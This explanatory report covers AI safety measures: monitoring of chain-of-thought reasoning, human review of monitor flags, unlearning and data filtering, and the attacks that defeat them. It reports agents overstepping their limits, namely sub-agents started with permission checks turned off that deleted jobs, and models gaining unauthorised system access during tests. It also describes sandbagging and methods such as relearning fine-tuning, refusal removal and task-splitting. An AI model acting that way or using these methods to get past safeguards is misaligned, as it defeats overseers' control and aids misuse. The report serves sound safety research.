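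A chain of thought can be incomplete and still be useful to a monitor. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model really reached its answer, and monitorable if a monitor can use it to predict something about the model's behaviour. If a model multiplying two long numbers skips the step 2 × 2 = 4, its reasoning is not fully faithful, but a monitor that knows basic arithmetic can still follow it.

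Anthropic makes a similar argument about Mythos Preview. The company has little confidence that any leading model writes out all of its reasoning. But a model can't use its written reasoning to work step by step through a topic it leaves out. It has to do that thinking within the computation for a single word or word fragment, which limits how elaborate a hidden plan can be. This argument would fail if the written reasoning contained a hidden code. To test for one, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well.

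Measuring monitorability is difficult because misbehaviour has to occur before a monitor can detect it. In one type of test, OpenAI changes the prompt and compares how often a behaviour occurs with and without the change. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer in 6 of 30 attempts without a hint and in 21 of 30 with one. The hint has raised the rate, and a good monitor should be able to tell from the model's reasoning that the hint played a part.

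Random variation can make a hint seem to have an effect when it has none, and the monitor then scores worse for missing something that never happened. During one large training run, monitorability on a sandbagging test seemed to fall. Guan and colleagues found that the model had largely stopped sandbagging on the test, and that the apparent fall was noise. They now use some of the attempts to decide whether a hint has an effect, and the rest to score the monitor.

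### How long the reasoning will stay readable

Reading a stronger model's reasoning works only while the model needs to write it down and does so in a form others can understand. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) tests whether a person can read the text and whether it contains all the reasoning needed for the answer. Several leading models scored well, but the test doesn't cover models that deliberately mislead their readers.

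Future training could make a model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that reasoning may drift away from ordinary language as developers use more reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers whether or not people can follow the steps. Researchers are also experimenting with models that do more of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of words. Rewarding a model for clean-looking reasoning can also teach it to misbehave without writing about it.

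For this reason, OpenAI and Anthropic try not to grade the reasoning during training, but both have done so by accident. OpenAI found the mistake in several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini, and saw no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April, partly to fix the errors that had exposed the reasoning to grading.

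OpenAI tested how well models can control properties of their own reasoning text when told to. Larger models did better, but control worsened as models reasoned for longer. OpenAI doubts that this skill is currently a major threat to monitoring.

Developers may also be able to train models to be easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that encourages a model to keep in its reasoning the details that bear on its output. The training uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. The method substantially restored monitorability in models that other training had made harder to read. In models that had not been made harder to read, it also improved predictions of safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks.

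Those gains extended to probes, which use the guarded model's own computation. A probe could help when a model's text omits something that influenced its answer, as in the 11.8% of cases above, but the developer has to train the probe on examples of the behaviour it should detect.

### Giving the monitor more time

A weaker monitor can also use more computing time. In Backdoor Code, the overseer judged each program five times and went with the majority. If each judgement were right 70% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority would be right about 84% of the time. The real gain is probably smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

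The monitor can also reason before it decides. Anthropic compared two versions of an Opus 4.6 monitor. Both could read the agent's reasoning, but only the second wrote out its own. The table shows the share of transcripts each version flagged.

| Transcripts | Monitor without its own reasoning | Monitor with its own reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial examples of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
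| Secret side tasks in SHADE-Arena, agent reasons at length | 94% | 97% |
| Secret side tasks in SHADE-Arena, agent does not | 89% | 94% |
| Side tasks that Mythos Preview completed in Minimal-LinuxBench | 70% | 93% |
| MonitorBench Hard, a set of 20 difficult cases | 90% | 87% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

The largest improvement was on Minimal-LinuxBench, where the share of missed cases fell from 30% to 7%. The small drop on MonitorBench Hard could easily be due to chance. Reasoning also tripled the number of flags on ordinary traffic, and most of those flags were probably false alarms.

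These rates are high for a monitor weaker than the model it watches. But in both side-task tests, the agent's secret instructions appear in its prompt, which Anthropic says may make the agent more likely to reveal what it is doing. A model with a hidden goal from training would have no such instructions to reveal. Monitors also did worse on very long transcripts, so Anthropic runs them many times during a task.

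### From a flag to a human decision

A monitor can pass hard cases to people, but people have time for very few of them. At Anthropic, a second automated stage discards about 95% of the flags from the main monitor, and researchers read roughly 50 transcripts a week. If agents produced a million transcripts in a week and the monitor flagged 1%, it would raise 10,000 flags and the second stage would keep 500. Researchers could read only one in ten of those.

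The second stage can also discard real problems. In a small test, Anthropic added five transcripts of staged misbehaviour to a day's traffic, and the second stage forwarded four of them. In two real incidents, Mythos Preview mistakenly deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but neither reached the researchers, probably because the later stage was meant to detect more serious dangers.

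This monitoring happens after the model has acted, so it works best for damage that the company can undo. Anthropic expects that a misaligned model would usually act more than once. If the monitor had a 90% chance of catching each act, the chance of missing both of two independent acts would be 1%, but detection would not undo permanent harm from a single act.

A good monitor also has to check the right traffic. According to rud.is, Anthropic's main monitor checks 25% of actions by the most common coding agents and 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools. A sampled record usually includes the earlier steps of the task, so one sample can reveal a lot. If sampling is random, the chance of checking at least one of ten actions is 94% at the higher rate and 2% at the lower one.

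Some agents were not monitored at all. In a case from the August report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster, and Anthropic neither logged nor monitored that employee's AI use. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing. It believes the deletion was a mistake, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this.

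Evaluations were another gap in monitoring. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests run by outside organisations. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the evaluations had ended. It has since extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its leading agents. For its own evaluations, it also built a classifier that checks for attempts to escape the test environment. If it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

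A human reviewer can still misjudge a monitor's alert. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, but reviewers dismissed some of the warnings as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

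## Removing dangerous knowledge from a model

Unlearning is meant to remove a dangerous ability from the model itself, so that even a successful jailbreak would produce nothing useful. Filters and monitors leave the ability intact and are meant to stop its misuse. In principle, unlearning could also protect an open-weight model, whose users can switch off any external filter.

According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), unlearning should ideally withstand attempts to extract the knowledge, unfamiliar situations such as questions in another language, and small amounts of fine-tuning (further training on a limited set of examples). The report warns that unlearning often fails to do this.

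### The WMDP benchmark

Researchers usually measure unlearning with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) test, introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Its 4,157 multiple-choice questions cover topics in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that are close to dangerous knowledge, and experts removed anything sensitive. A model with a low score probably knows too little to help with a weapon. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model may know many facts but be unable to combine them into a plan.

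The experts had set aside 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish. A model scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public test is a reasonable proxy.

However, a model can score well above chance on the test without knowing the answers. Each question has four options, so random guessing gives 25%, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gives 46% on the biology questions. A change in a model's score is therefore better evidence of what the model knows than a single score is.

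### How RMU works

Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method called representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. It alters a model's activations, the internal numbers that probes read. The developer needs a "forget set" of texts about the dangerous subject and a "retain set" of ordinary text, for which the researchers used Wikipedia articles. Training then lowers the sum of two losses, both measured at one chosen layer of the network:

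forget loss = average of ‖a(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens *t* of the dangerous texts

retain loss = average of ‖a(t) − a₀(t)‖² over the tokens *t* of the ordinary texts

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here a(t) is the list of activations for token t in the model being trained, and a₀(t) is the corresponding list from the original model. The direction *u* is chosen at random and stays fixed during training, *c* sets how far to push the activations in that direction, and α sets how much the retain loss counts. The double bars with the small 2 mean the sum of the squared differences.

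Suppose each token had only two activations and c·u were (6, 8). A dangerous token with activations (3, 1) would contribute 3² + 7² = 58 to the forget loss. Moving it to (5, 7) would reduce its contribution to 2. If the same change to the network also moved an ordinary token from (2, 4) to (2, 5), it would add 1 to the retain loss. With α = 10, the total loss would fall from 58 to 2 + 10 × 1 = 12, so training would push the network toward this change.

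After enough training, dangerous texts produce large activations in a meaningless direction, which the later layers cannot process properly. RMU adjusts the parameters of only three layers, so it takes little compute but leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

### RMU's original results and its standing now

RMU looked effective in its first tests. It lowered the accuracy of Yi-34B, an open-weight model, from 75% to 31% on the biology questions and from 50% to 29% on the cybersecurity questions. Accuracy on MMLU, the predecessor of the general test MMLU-Pro, fell only from 73% to 71%. Most of the damage was in neighbouring subjects. A smaller model, for example, lost much of its introductory knowledge of virology and computer security.

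A score of 31% is lower than a model could get by always picking the longest answer. RMU therefore seems to disrupt how a model processes such questions as well as its knowledge of the subject. In a small test with one question from each subject, a gradient-based attack got the original Yi-34B to answer in under 50 steps. After RMU, the model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. But Li and colleagues suspected that RMU might hide knowledge more than remove it, and said their work did not address relearning in open-weight models.

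Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, restored most of the dangerous abilities of RMU models by fine-tuning them on ten examples unrelated to the removed subject. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B and then retrained the model a little on the forgotten material. Its accuracy rose by 27 percentage points, averaged over biology and cybersecurity. With an adaptive version of RMU, the rise was 30 points. Some other methods appeared to resist relearning, but only because they had severely damaged the model's general abilities.

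Researchers still use RMU as a baseline for new methods. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a method that lowers WMDP scores further than RMU on two small models and preserves slightly more of their general knowledge. That comparison measures how much a model appears to forget, not how easily the knowledge returns.

### Why the knowledge comes back

Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples cannot teach a model biology, so the knowledge must still have been in its parameters, and the fine-tuning only removed whatever was blocking it.

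Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using small, 100-million-parameter models. They trained one model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on English and Korean text until the two behaved almost identically. Judged by its outputs alone, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean.

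The researchers then trained both models on Korean text, and the formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster. A third model, which had been trained from random parameters to copy the same English-only outputs, learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show whether knowledge is gone, because two models can give the same answers when only one of them could recover a skill in a few training steps.

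### Removing refusals from open-weight models

Refusal training is even easier to undo, since it changes only which requests a model answers. Panfilov and colleagues, for example, removed the refusals from their attacker models, which kept nearly all of their ability.

Making refusals resistant to fine-tuning has proved difficult. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, ran five fine-tuning attacks on Llama-3-8B. After these attacks, jailbreaks succeeded on an average of 72.5% of harmful requests. The rate was still 63.9% for a version the researchers had specially hardened, and that version's score on a conversation test had fallen from 8.1 to 6.3.

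An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that simple, well-known methods raised attack success rates on models with defences against fine-tuning from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

To learn how dangerous an open-weight model is, a developer should therefore test it without its refusals. In July 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no public evidence that leading open-weight developers did this thoroughly. The next month, however, OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study in which it fine-tuned a model for misuse.

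### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamirisa and colleagues had more success with knowledge than with refusals. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), lets the developer rehearse the attack before release:

1. The developer applies an ordinary unlearning method.
2. A simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps to recover the knowledge.
3. The developer adjusts the original model so that the attacked copy would have remained unsure of the answers.
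4. A second loss, similar to RMU's retain loss, keeps the model's other abilities in place.

The developer repeats steps 2 to 4 hundreds of times with different attacks. The researchers then tested the finished model against 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The attacks raised an RMU model's score on the biology questions from 31% to an average of 65%, close to the untreated model's 71%. They raised the TAR model's score from 28% to only 35%.

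TAR lowered the model's accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects from 67% to 55% when the researchers removed biology, and by about 11 percentage points on average across the three subjects they removed. TAR also protected less well against kinds of fine-tuning that the developer had not rehearsed. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to use it as a comparison, partly because two earlier studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent.

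Newer work also finds that protection is limited. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) removed a tendency to deceive from two models and trained them to resist its return. In one model, deception stayed at about 4% after fine-tuning on ten deceptive examples but reached about 84% after 25, compared with roughly 24% in the other model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes a different defence but says developers should not treat it as a complete guarantee, since attackers have other ways to recover knowledge.

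### Filtering the training data

All these methods try to remove knowledge a model has already learned. A developer can instead filter the dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. In one version, they then ran a small classifier on some of these documents and kept those it classified as harmless. The stricter version discarded every document with at least two keywords, about 8% to 9% of the total. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and they saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

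The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text related to the removed subject. Earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, disrupts a model's activations on dangerous subjects.

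The attack still used only about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training and took roughly 17 hours on two specialised chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to fine-tune a model for 100 steps could probably continue for thousands more at little extra cost.

The filtered models could still use the information they had never learned when it was in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

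Filtering also does little about harmful tendencies such as toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works best for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. If so, a skill such as finding software vulnerabilities should be harder to filter out, because it overlaps with ordinary programming. The study tested only multiple-choice biology, on models weaker than other open-weight models of their size, so it doesn't show how well filtering would work in a leading model.

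### The methods under a single attack

Studies use such different attacks that their step counts are hard to compare. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran the same attack on many defences and counted the steps until a model scored 60% on the WMDP biology questions. They repeated the attack at several learning rates, which set how much each step changes the model. The table leaves out the lowest rate.

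| Model | Score before the attack | Steps to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untreated | 48% | 10–30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with RMU | 26% | 23–40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with TAR | 29% | 66–126 |
| Filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* | 41% | 126 at one learning rate; not reached in 510 steps at another |

At each of these learning rates, RMU delayed the attacker by only 10 to 13 steps compared with the untreated model. TAR added about 45 to 95 steps. At the lowest rate, neither model reached 60% within 510 steps, but an attacker can choose a higher one.

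The filtered model's 126 steps are far below the 10,000 that O'Brien and colleagues reported, but the two studies measured different things. The untreated Llama model gained more than 10 points within 30 steps, far too little training to learn much biology, so some of the gain probably came from practice with the question style. O'Brien and colleagues instead trained their models on scientific documents and scored them on versions of the test that were harder to game. The safest conclusion is that filtering held up best in both studies, by a margin that depends heavily on the attack.

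Rosati and colleagues also asked how much any defence could slow an attacker down. Fine-tuning reduces a model's errors in small steps, and the more sharply the errors change with the parameters, the smaller each step has to be. Their method leaves the model's answers unchanged but makes its errors so sensitive to the parameters that ordinary fine-tuning breaks the model. In their tests, it stopped the attack at every learning rate they tried.

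But the researchers also prove that a knowledgeable attacker can reverse such a defence by adding layers to the model. The number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the defence's strength. If the developer squares the strength, from 1,000 to a million, for example, the attacker needs only about twice as many extra layers. The researchers therefore see their method as protection against accidental misuse and a modest obstacle to determined attackers. They argue that stronger security will require a defence that does something other than slow training down.

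### Distillation after unlearning

The experiment with Korean suggests an alternative to filtering that takes less compute. If a new model copies an unlearned one, it picks up the behaviour without the hidden knowledge. Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods, including RMU, and the copies relearned the removed skills much more slowly than the unlearned originals did.

Training a copy from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. They mix each parameter with random noise:

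new parameter = (1 − m) × old parameter + m × s × noise

With *m* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.1, a parameter of 0.50 and a noise value of −0.30 give a new parameter of (0.4 × 0.50) + (0.6 × 0.1 × −0.30), or about 0.18. The damaged model is then trained to copy the unlearned model's outputs until it works properly again. A larger *m* destroys more of the hidden knowledge but makes the repair take longer.

At its strongest setting, this method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% as much computing power as that retraining, and only 0.01% of the training data had to be labelled as wanted or unwanted. Even 60% of the cost of training a leading model would be a huge sum. But many developers already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and they could add unlearning before that step at little extra cost.

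These results come from tiny models that unlearned Korean or multiplication. On Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, the method slowed relearning of the WMDP subjects, but the model's MMLU score dropped by nearly 5%. Other methods achieved a similar balance between slowing relearning and preserving the MMLU score. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

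### Unlearning in closed models

Most of these attacks require access to a model's parameters, so unlearning can serve as a second line of defence in closed models. If a jailbreak gets past the classifiers, the model may still lack the knowledge to answer.

Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through an API, which could restore knowledge the developer removed. Li and colleagues point out that the developer can run unlearning again before serving the customised model. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) presents a method that makes this easier, because the developer can save its changes and reapply them after the customer's fine-tuning. The method does not resist full fine-tuning by itself, so it depends on the developer controlling the service.

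A closed service can also restore knowledge for people who need it. Li and colleagues suggest giving approved researchers the original model and everyone else the unlearned one. O'Brien and colleagues propose letting trusted users connect a filtered model to a database of the missing information. This relies on the model's ability to use information it is given, which attackers can also exploit in an open-weight model.

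### What a second model adds

Suppose an attacker has a filtered open-weight model that reasons well but lacks knowledge of a dangerous subject, and an older, weaker model that was trained on unfiltered data about that subject. The attacker can have the older model write out the facts, then put them in the newer model's prompt for it to reason about. This requires no fine-tuning, and the older model does not have to be good at planning.

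The second model could also write training data. O'Brien and colleagues expect data, more than computing power, to be the main obstacle to restoring knowledge in a filtered model. The WMDP questions and documents, a fairly harmless substitute for real weapons knowledge, cost over $200,000 to produce, and the real knowledge could be harder to gather. But the same researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite all their biology documents with deliberate errors, and found that the false information protected a model no better than filtering alone. A model that knew the subject and had no safeguards could presumably write accurate documents just as cheaply.

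An attacker with access to a comparable untreated model can use it instead of the treated one. Studies of tamper resistance mostly set this possibility aside. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that attackers won't spend a large fraction of the cost of training a model, because with that budget they could train their own without safeguards. Rosati and colleagues likewise exclude attackers who can train or distil a replacement. But once another developer publishes a comparable untreated model, attackers can download it without having to train one.

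The usefulness of unlearning depends on how far the defender's model is ahead of the attacker's in the removed subject. A developer's model could lead on every general test, and unlearning would still achieve little if attackers could get the same facts from an older open-weight model.

An attacker without a second model can search the scientific literature. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in that case, because a person who can find the right paper could also read it. This argument is convincing for single facts, but less so when a capable model can combine hundreds of papers, most of which the user would not understand.

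### Raising the cost for attackers

Supporters of removal can reply that it doesn't have to stop everyone. Someone with no technical training is unlikely to fine-tune a model or assemble a set of documents, and prompts alone cannot extract facts a model never learned. Filtering also prevents accidents, such as a company restoring dangerous knowledge while training a model on its own files.

Methods like RMU add almost no work for an attacker, who can undo them with a few examples and a few dozen training steps. The argument is stronger for filtering training data, because the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. If that took $50,000 of expert work, it would deter most individuals.

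However, a skilled group has to pay that cost only once. If it published the restored model and 1,000 people downloaded it, the cost would come to $50 per person. Platforms that host models could delete the copies they found, which would slow the spread but not reverse it. Removal therefore protects best against unskilled people acting alone, and only until someone shares a restored version.

Filtering is also more useful before the knowledge is available elsewhere. Filtering the first open-weight model that can help with a particular weapon would deny attackers help they can't get any other way, but it would change almost nothing if five comparable models already offered the same help. The benefit therefore depends on what every other leading developer does, because a single unfiltered release can end it. Developers also have to decide before training begins whether to filter, often months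 before they know what their competitors will publish.

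## Using a guarded model to strengthen an unguarded one

An attacker whose open-weight model is too weak for a harmful task can get help from a stronger guarded model without asking it for anything harmful. The guarded model's safeguards work as intended, so this is not a bypass. The attacker also still needs the guarded model, which distinguishes this from substitution. The help is most useful when the guarded model is much more capable, because if the two models were equally capable, the attacker's own model could do the whole task.

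### Splitting a task between two models

Many harmful tasks combine a hard but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave the hard part to a strong model that refuses harmful requests and the easy part to a weak model that rarely refuses.

In one test, the attacker wanted a working program with a deliberate security flaw, which a criminal might slip into software other people use. Claude 3 Opus wrote a secure program, and a weaker open-weight model then added the flaw. GPT-4 judged whether the result both worked and contained the flaw. The table shows success rates over 300 cases. For the weak model alone, it gives the higher of two rates, one from writing the flawed program in a single step and one from doing both steps itself.

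| Weak model | Alone | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 31% |

Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone because it nearly always refused. The weak models usually answered but often could not write a working program. The increase from 3% to 43% is the largest of the five, and the gain with Mixtral is small enough to be due to chance.

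For tasks that are hard for a person to split, the researchers had the weak model invent related harmless tasks, which the strong model solved. The weak model then used the solutions as examples. On 130 requests for hacking scripts, Mixtral and Claude 3 Opus together succeeded 22% of the time, while no model exceeded 11% alone.

GPT-4 may have misjudged some results, but the researchers graded another test by hand, without knowing which system had produced each result. This test measured how often systems could produce explicit images, which the image generator DALL-E 3 refuses to make. For scenes in unrealistic settings, the best single model succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 30% for DALL-E 3 and an open-weight model used together.

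Jones and colleagues expect the problem to grow as both models improve. In the programming test, the weak model's ability mattered more than the strong model's. With Llama 2 70B, replacing the smallest Claude 3 model with the largest raised the success rate only from 39% to 43%, presumably because even the smallest could already write most of the programs. A new open-weight release can therefore make an unchanged guarded model more useful to attackers, so the researchers recommend retesting a model as long as it is in service.

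All these models are now old, and the researchers did not try hard to jailbreak the strong ones. A good jailbreak might have worked better than splitting the task, but splitting would still work against a model that nobody could jailbreak.

### Training a weak model on harmless answers

An attacker who splits tasks needs the strong model each time. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, needed it only to produce training data. Their method has three steps:

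1. The attacker writes harmless questions in a field close to the harmful subject.
2. The guarded model answers them.
3. The attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model, whose refusals someone has already removed, on the questions and answers.

The attacker can then run the fine-tuned model privately, where the guarded model's developer cannot see what it does.

The researchers tested this on eight chemical weapons tasks that Anthropic had used to test its first Constitutional Classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 5,000 harmless chemistry questions. The researchers had first removed questions about substances with a plausible weapons use so that any improvement would come from harmless material, a precaution that a real attacker would have no reason to take.

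Anthropic's earlier tests graded answers by counting technical keywords, but an answer can contain all the right words and still include a mistake that makes it useless. When Kaunismaa and colleagues planted mistakes in good answers, keyword counting lowered the score for only 10.5% of the altered answers.

An anchored comparison replaced the earlier grading method. A capable model identifies three or four subgoals for each task, and another compares the tested answer with fixed reference answers on each subgoal. The final score runs from 0 to 8, where 4 means the answer is as good as the references. This method caught 50.9% of the planted mistakes.

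Chemical weapons experts also compared 120 pairs of answers from four of the tasks. The anchored comparison matched the experts' choice 88% of the time, compared with 75% for keyword counting. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched it 72% of the time. The anchored comparison is clearly better, but it misses about half of serious mistakes. It also grades only the text, so a high score does not mean that someone could follow the instructions successfully.

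### How much of the gap the training closes

The researchers express the improvement as the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (fine-tuned − weak) / (strong − weak)

"Weak" is the open-weight model's score before fine-tuning, and "fine-tuned" is its score afterwards. "Strong" is the score of the strong model with its safeguards bypassed. If the weak model scored 2.0, the strong model 4.5 and the fine-tuned model 3.0, the training would have recovered (3.0 − 2.0) / (4.5 − 2.0), or 40% of the gap. A result of 0% means the training did not help, and 100% means the fine-tuned model matches the strong one.

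Llama 3.3 70B recovered an average of 38.8% of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet across the eight tasks. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the four open-weight models, recovered 24.7%. Keyword counting would have given Llama 3.3 70B 61.5%, perhaps because a model can pick up technical vocabulary faster than it learns to use it correctly.

Fine-tuning alone does not explain the improvement. Models trained on their own answers, or on a similar or larger amount of chemistry textbook text, improved little or got worse. The researchers also kept the answers to similar lengths, because the judge tends to rate longer ones higher.

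### Stronger teachers and more data

A newer guarded model makes a better teacher. Training Llama 3.3 70B on answers from Claude Opus 4 recovered 71.1% of the gap, still measured against the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the invented example, if a newer strong model scored 7.0 and its answers raised the weak model from 2.0 to 3.8, the weak model would recover 72% of the gap to the older strong model but only 36% of the gap to the newer one.

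An attacker can become more capable while staying far behind the best model. If a harmful task requires a fixed level of skill, the attacker's absolute skill matters more than its gap with the best model.

More data also helps. On some tasks, the fine-tuned model kept improving up to 10,000 examples, while on others it stopped improving at around 500. Attackers can collect as many answers as they can pay for without getting banned.

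The subject of the training data matters too. Training on harmless questions from the closest field recovered 33.7% of the gap, compared with 16.9% for biology and 11.2% and 7.4% for two more distant areas of chemistry. Answers in all these fields were similar in length and format, so the model must have learned more than Claude's style.

This result offers developers some hope, because they might only have to restrict one neighbouring field, but that restriction could greatly hinder honest users. Kaunismaa and colleagues tried their method on an early system with Constitutional Classifiers, which refused 99.92% of their harmless chemistry questions, making it too strict for most chemistry students. They then found other harmless questions that the system would answer. Training on about 4,000 of those answers recovered 49.0% of the gap, compared with 47.2% for answers from a similar model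 without classifiers, so the classifiers gave essentially no protection against this method.

Training on harmful answers works better than training on harmless ones, probably because harmful answers are closer to the test tasks. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the teacher, harmful answers recovered 50.9% of the gap, compared with 33.7% for harmless answers. Safeguards that keep harmful answers out of an attacker's data therefore reduce the benefit by about a third. But harmless answers from the stronger Claude Opus 4 helped more than harmful ones from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a better teacher can more than offset this reduction.

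### Distillation by competing developers

Kaunismaa and colleagues' method is a small, narrowly targeted form of distillation. AI companies use the technique on a much larger scale, often on their own models. For example, Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

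Toner says that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of building its own model, but cannot copy the whole of another model the way stealing its parameters would.

Developers can train their own model on a strong model's answers. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). Developers also collect a strong model's written reasoning, use the strong model to grade their own model's answers, or have it create tasks for their model to practise on.

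Distillation, which does not transfer a model's safeguards, may also transfer dangerous skills that nobody asked about. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that distilling a leading model can help a developer reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, even if the data contains little about those subjects. It attributes this to general reasoning ability, which improves performance on nearly every task.

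Anthropic gives no figures for this effect, and Kaunismaa and colleagues found that the benefit fell quickly as the training subject became less similar to the test subject. Both findings could be true, because a few thousand answers may mainly teach a subject, while millions of examples with written reasoning may improve a model more broadly.

### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of secretly collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, it described further campaigns by seven developers. The table gives the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to each.

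| Developer | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total |

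The seventh developer, SenseTime, bought recordings of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. The customers thought they were using a Chinese model, and some of the requests contained passwords or other confidential information.

The number of exchanges can overstate the number of training examples, because developers used some exchanges to clean or grade data they already had, and one programming task can take many exchanges. But Anthropic can count only the activity it detects, so the total may be higher. According to Lawfare, an earlier letter to US lawmakers attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June.

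Other American companies made similar complaints. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs and had hidden the source of their requests. In April, the White House accused groups based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

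The three developers that Anthropic named in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied the US government's accusations and said Beijing takes intellectual property seriously, according to TechRadar's *US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations*. In July talks, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments.

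In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The three US agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

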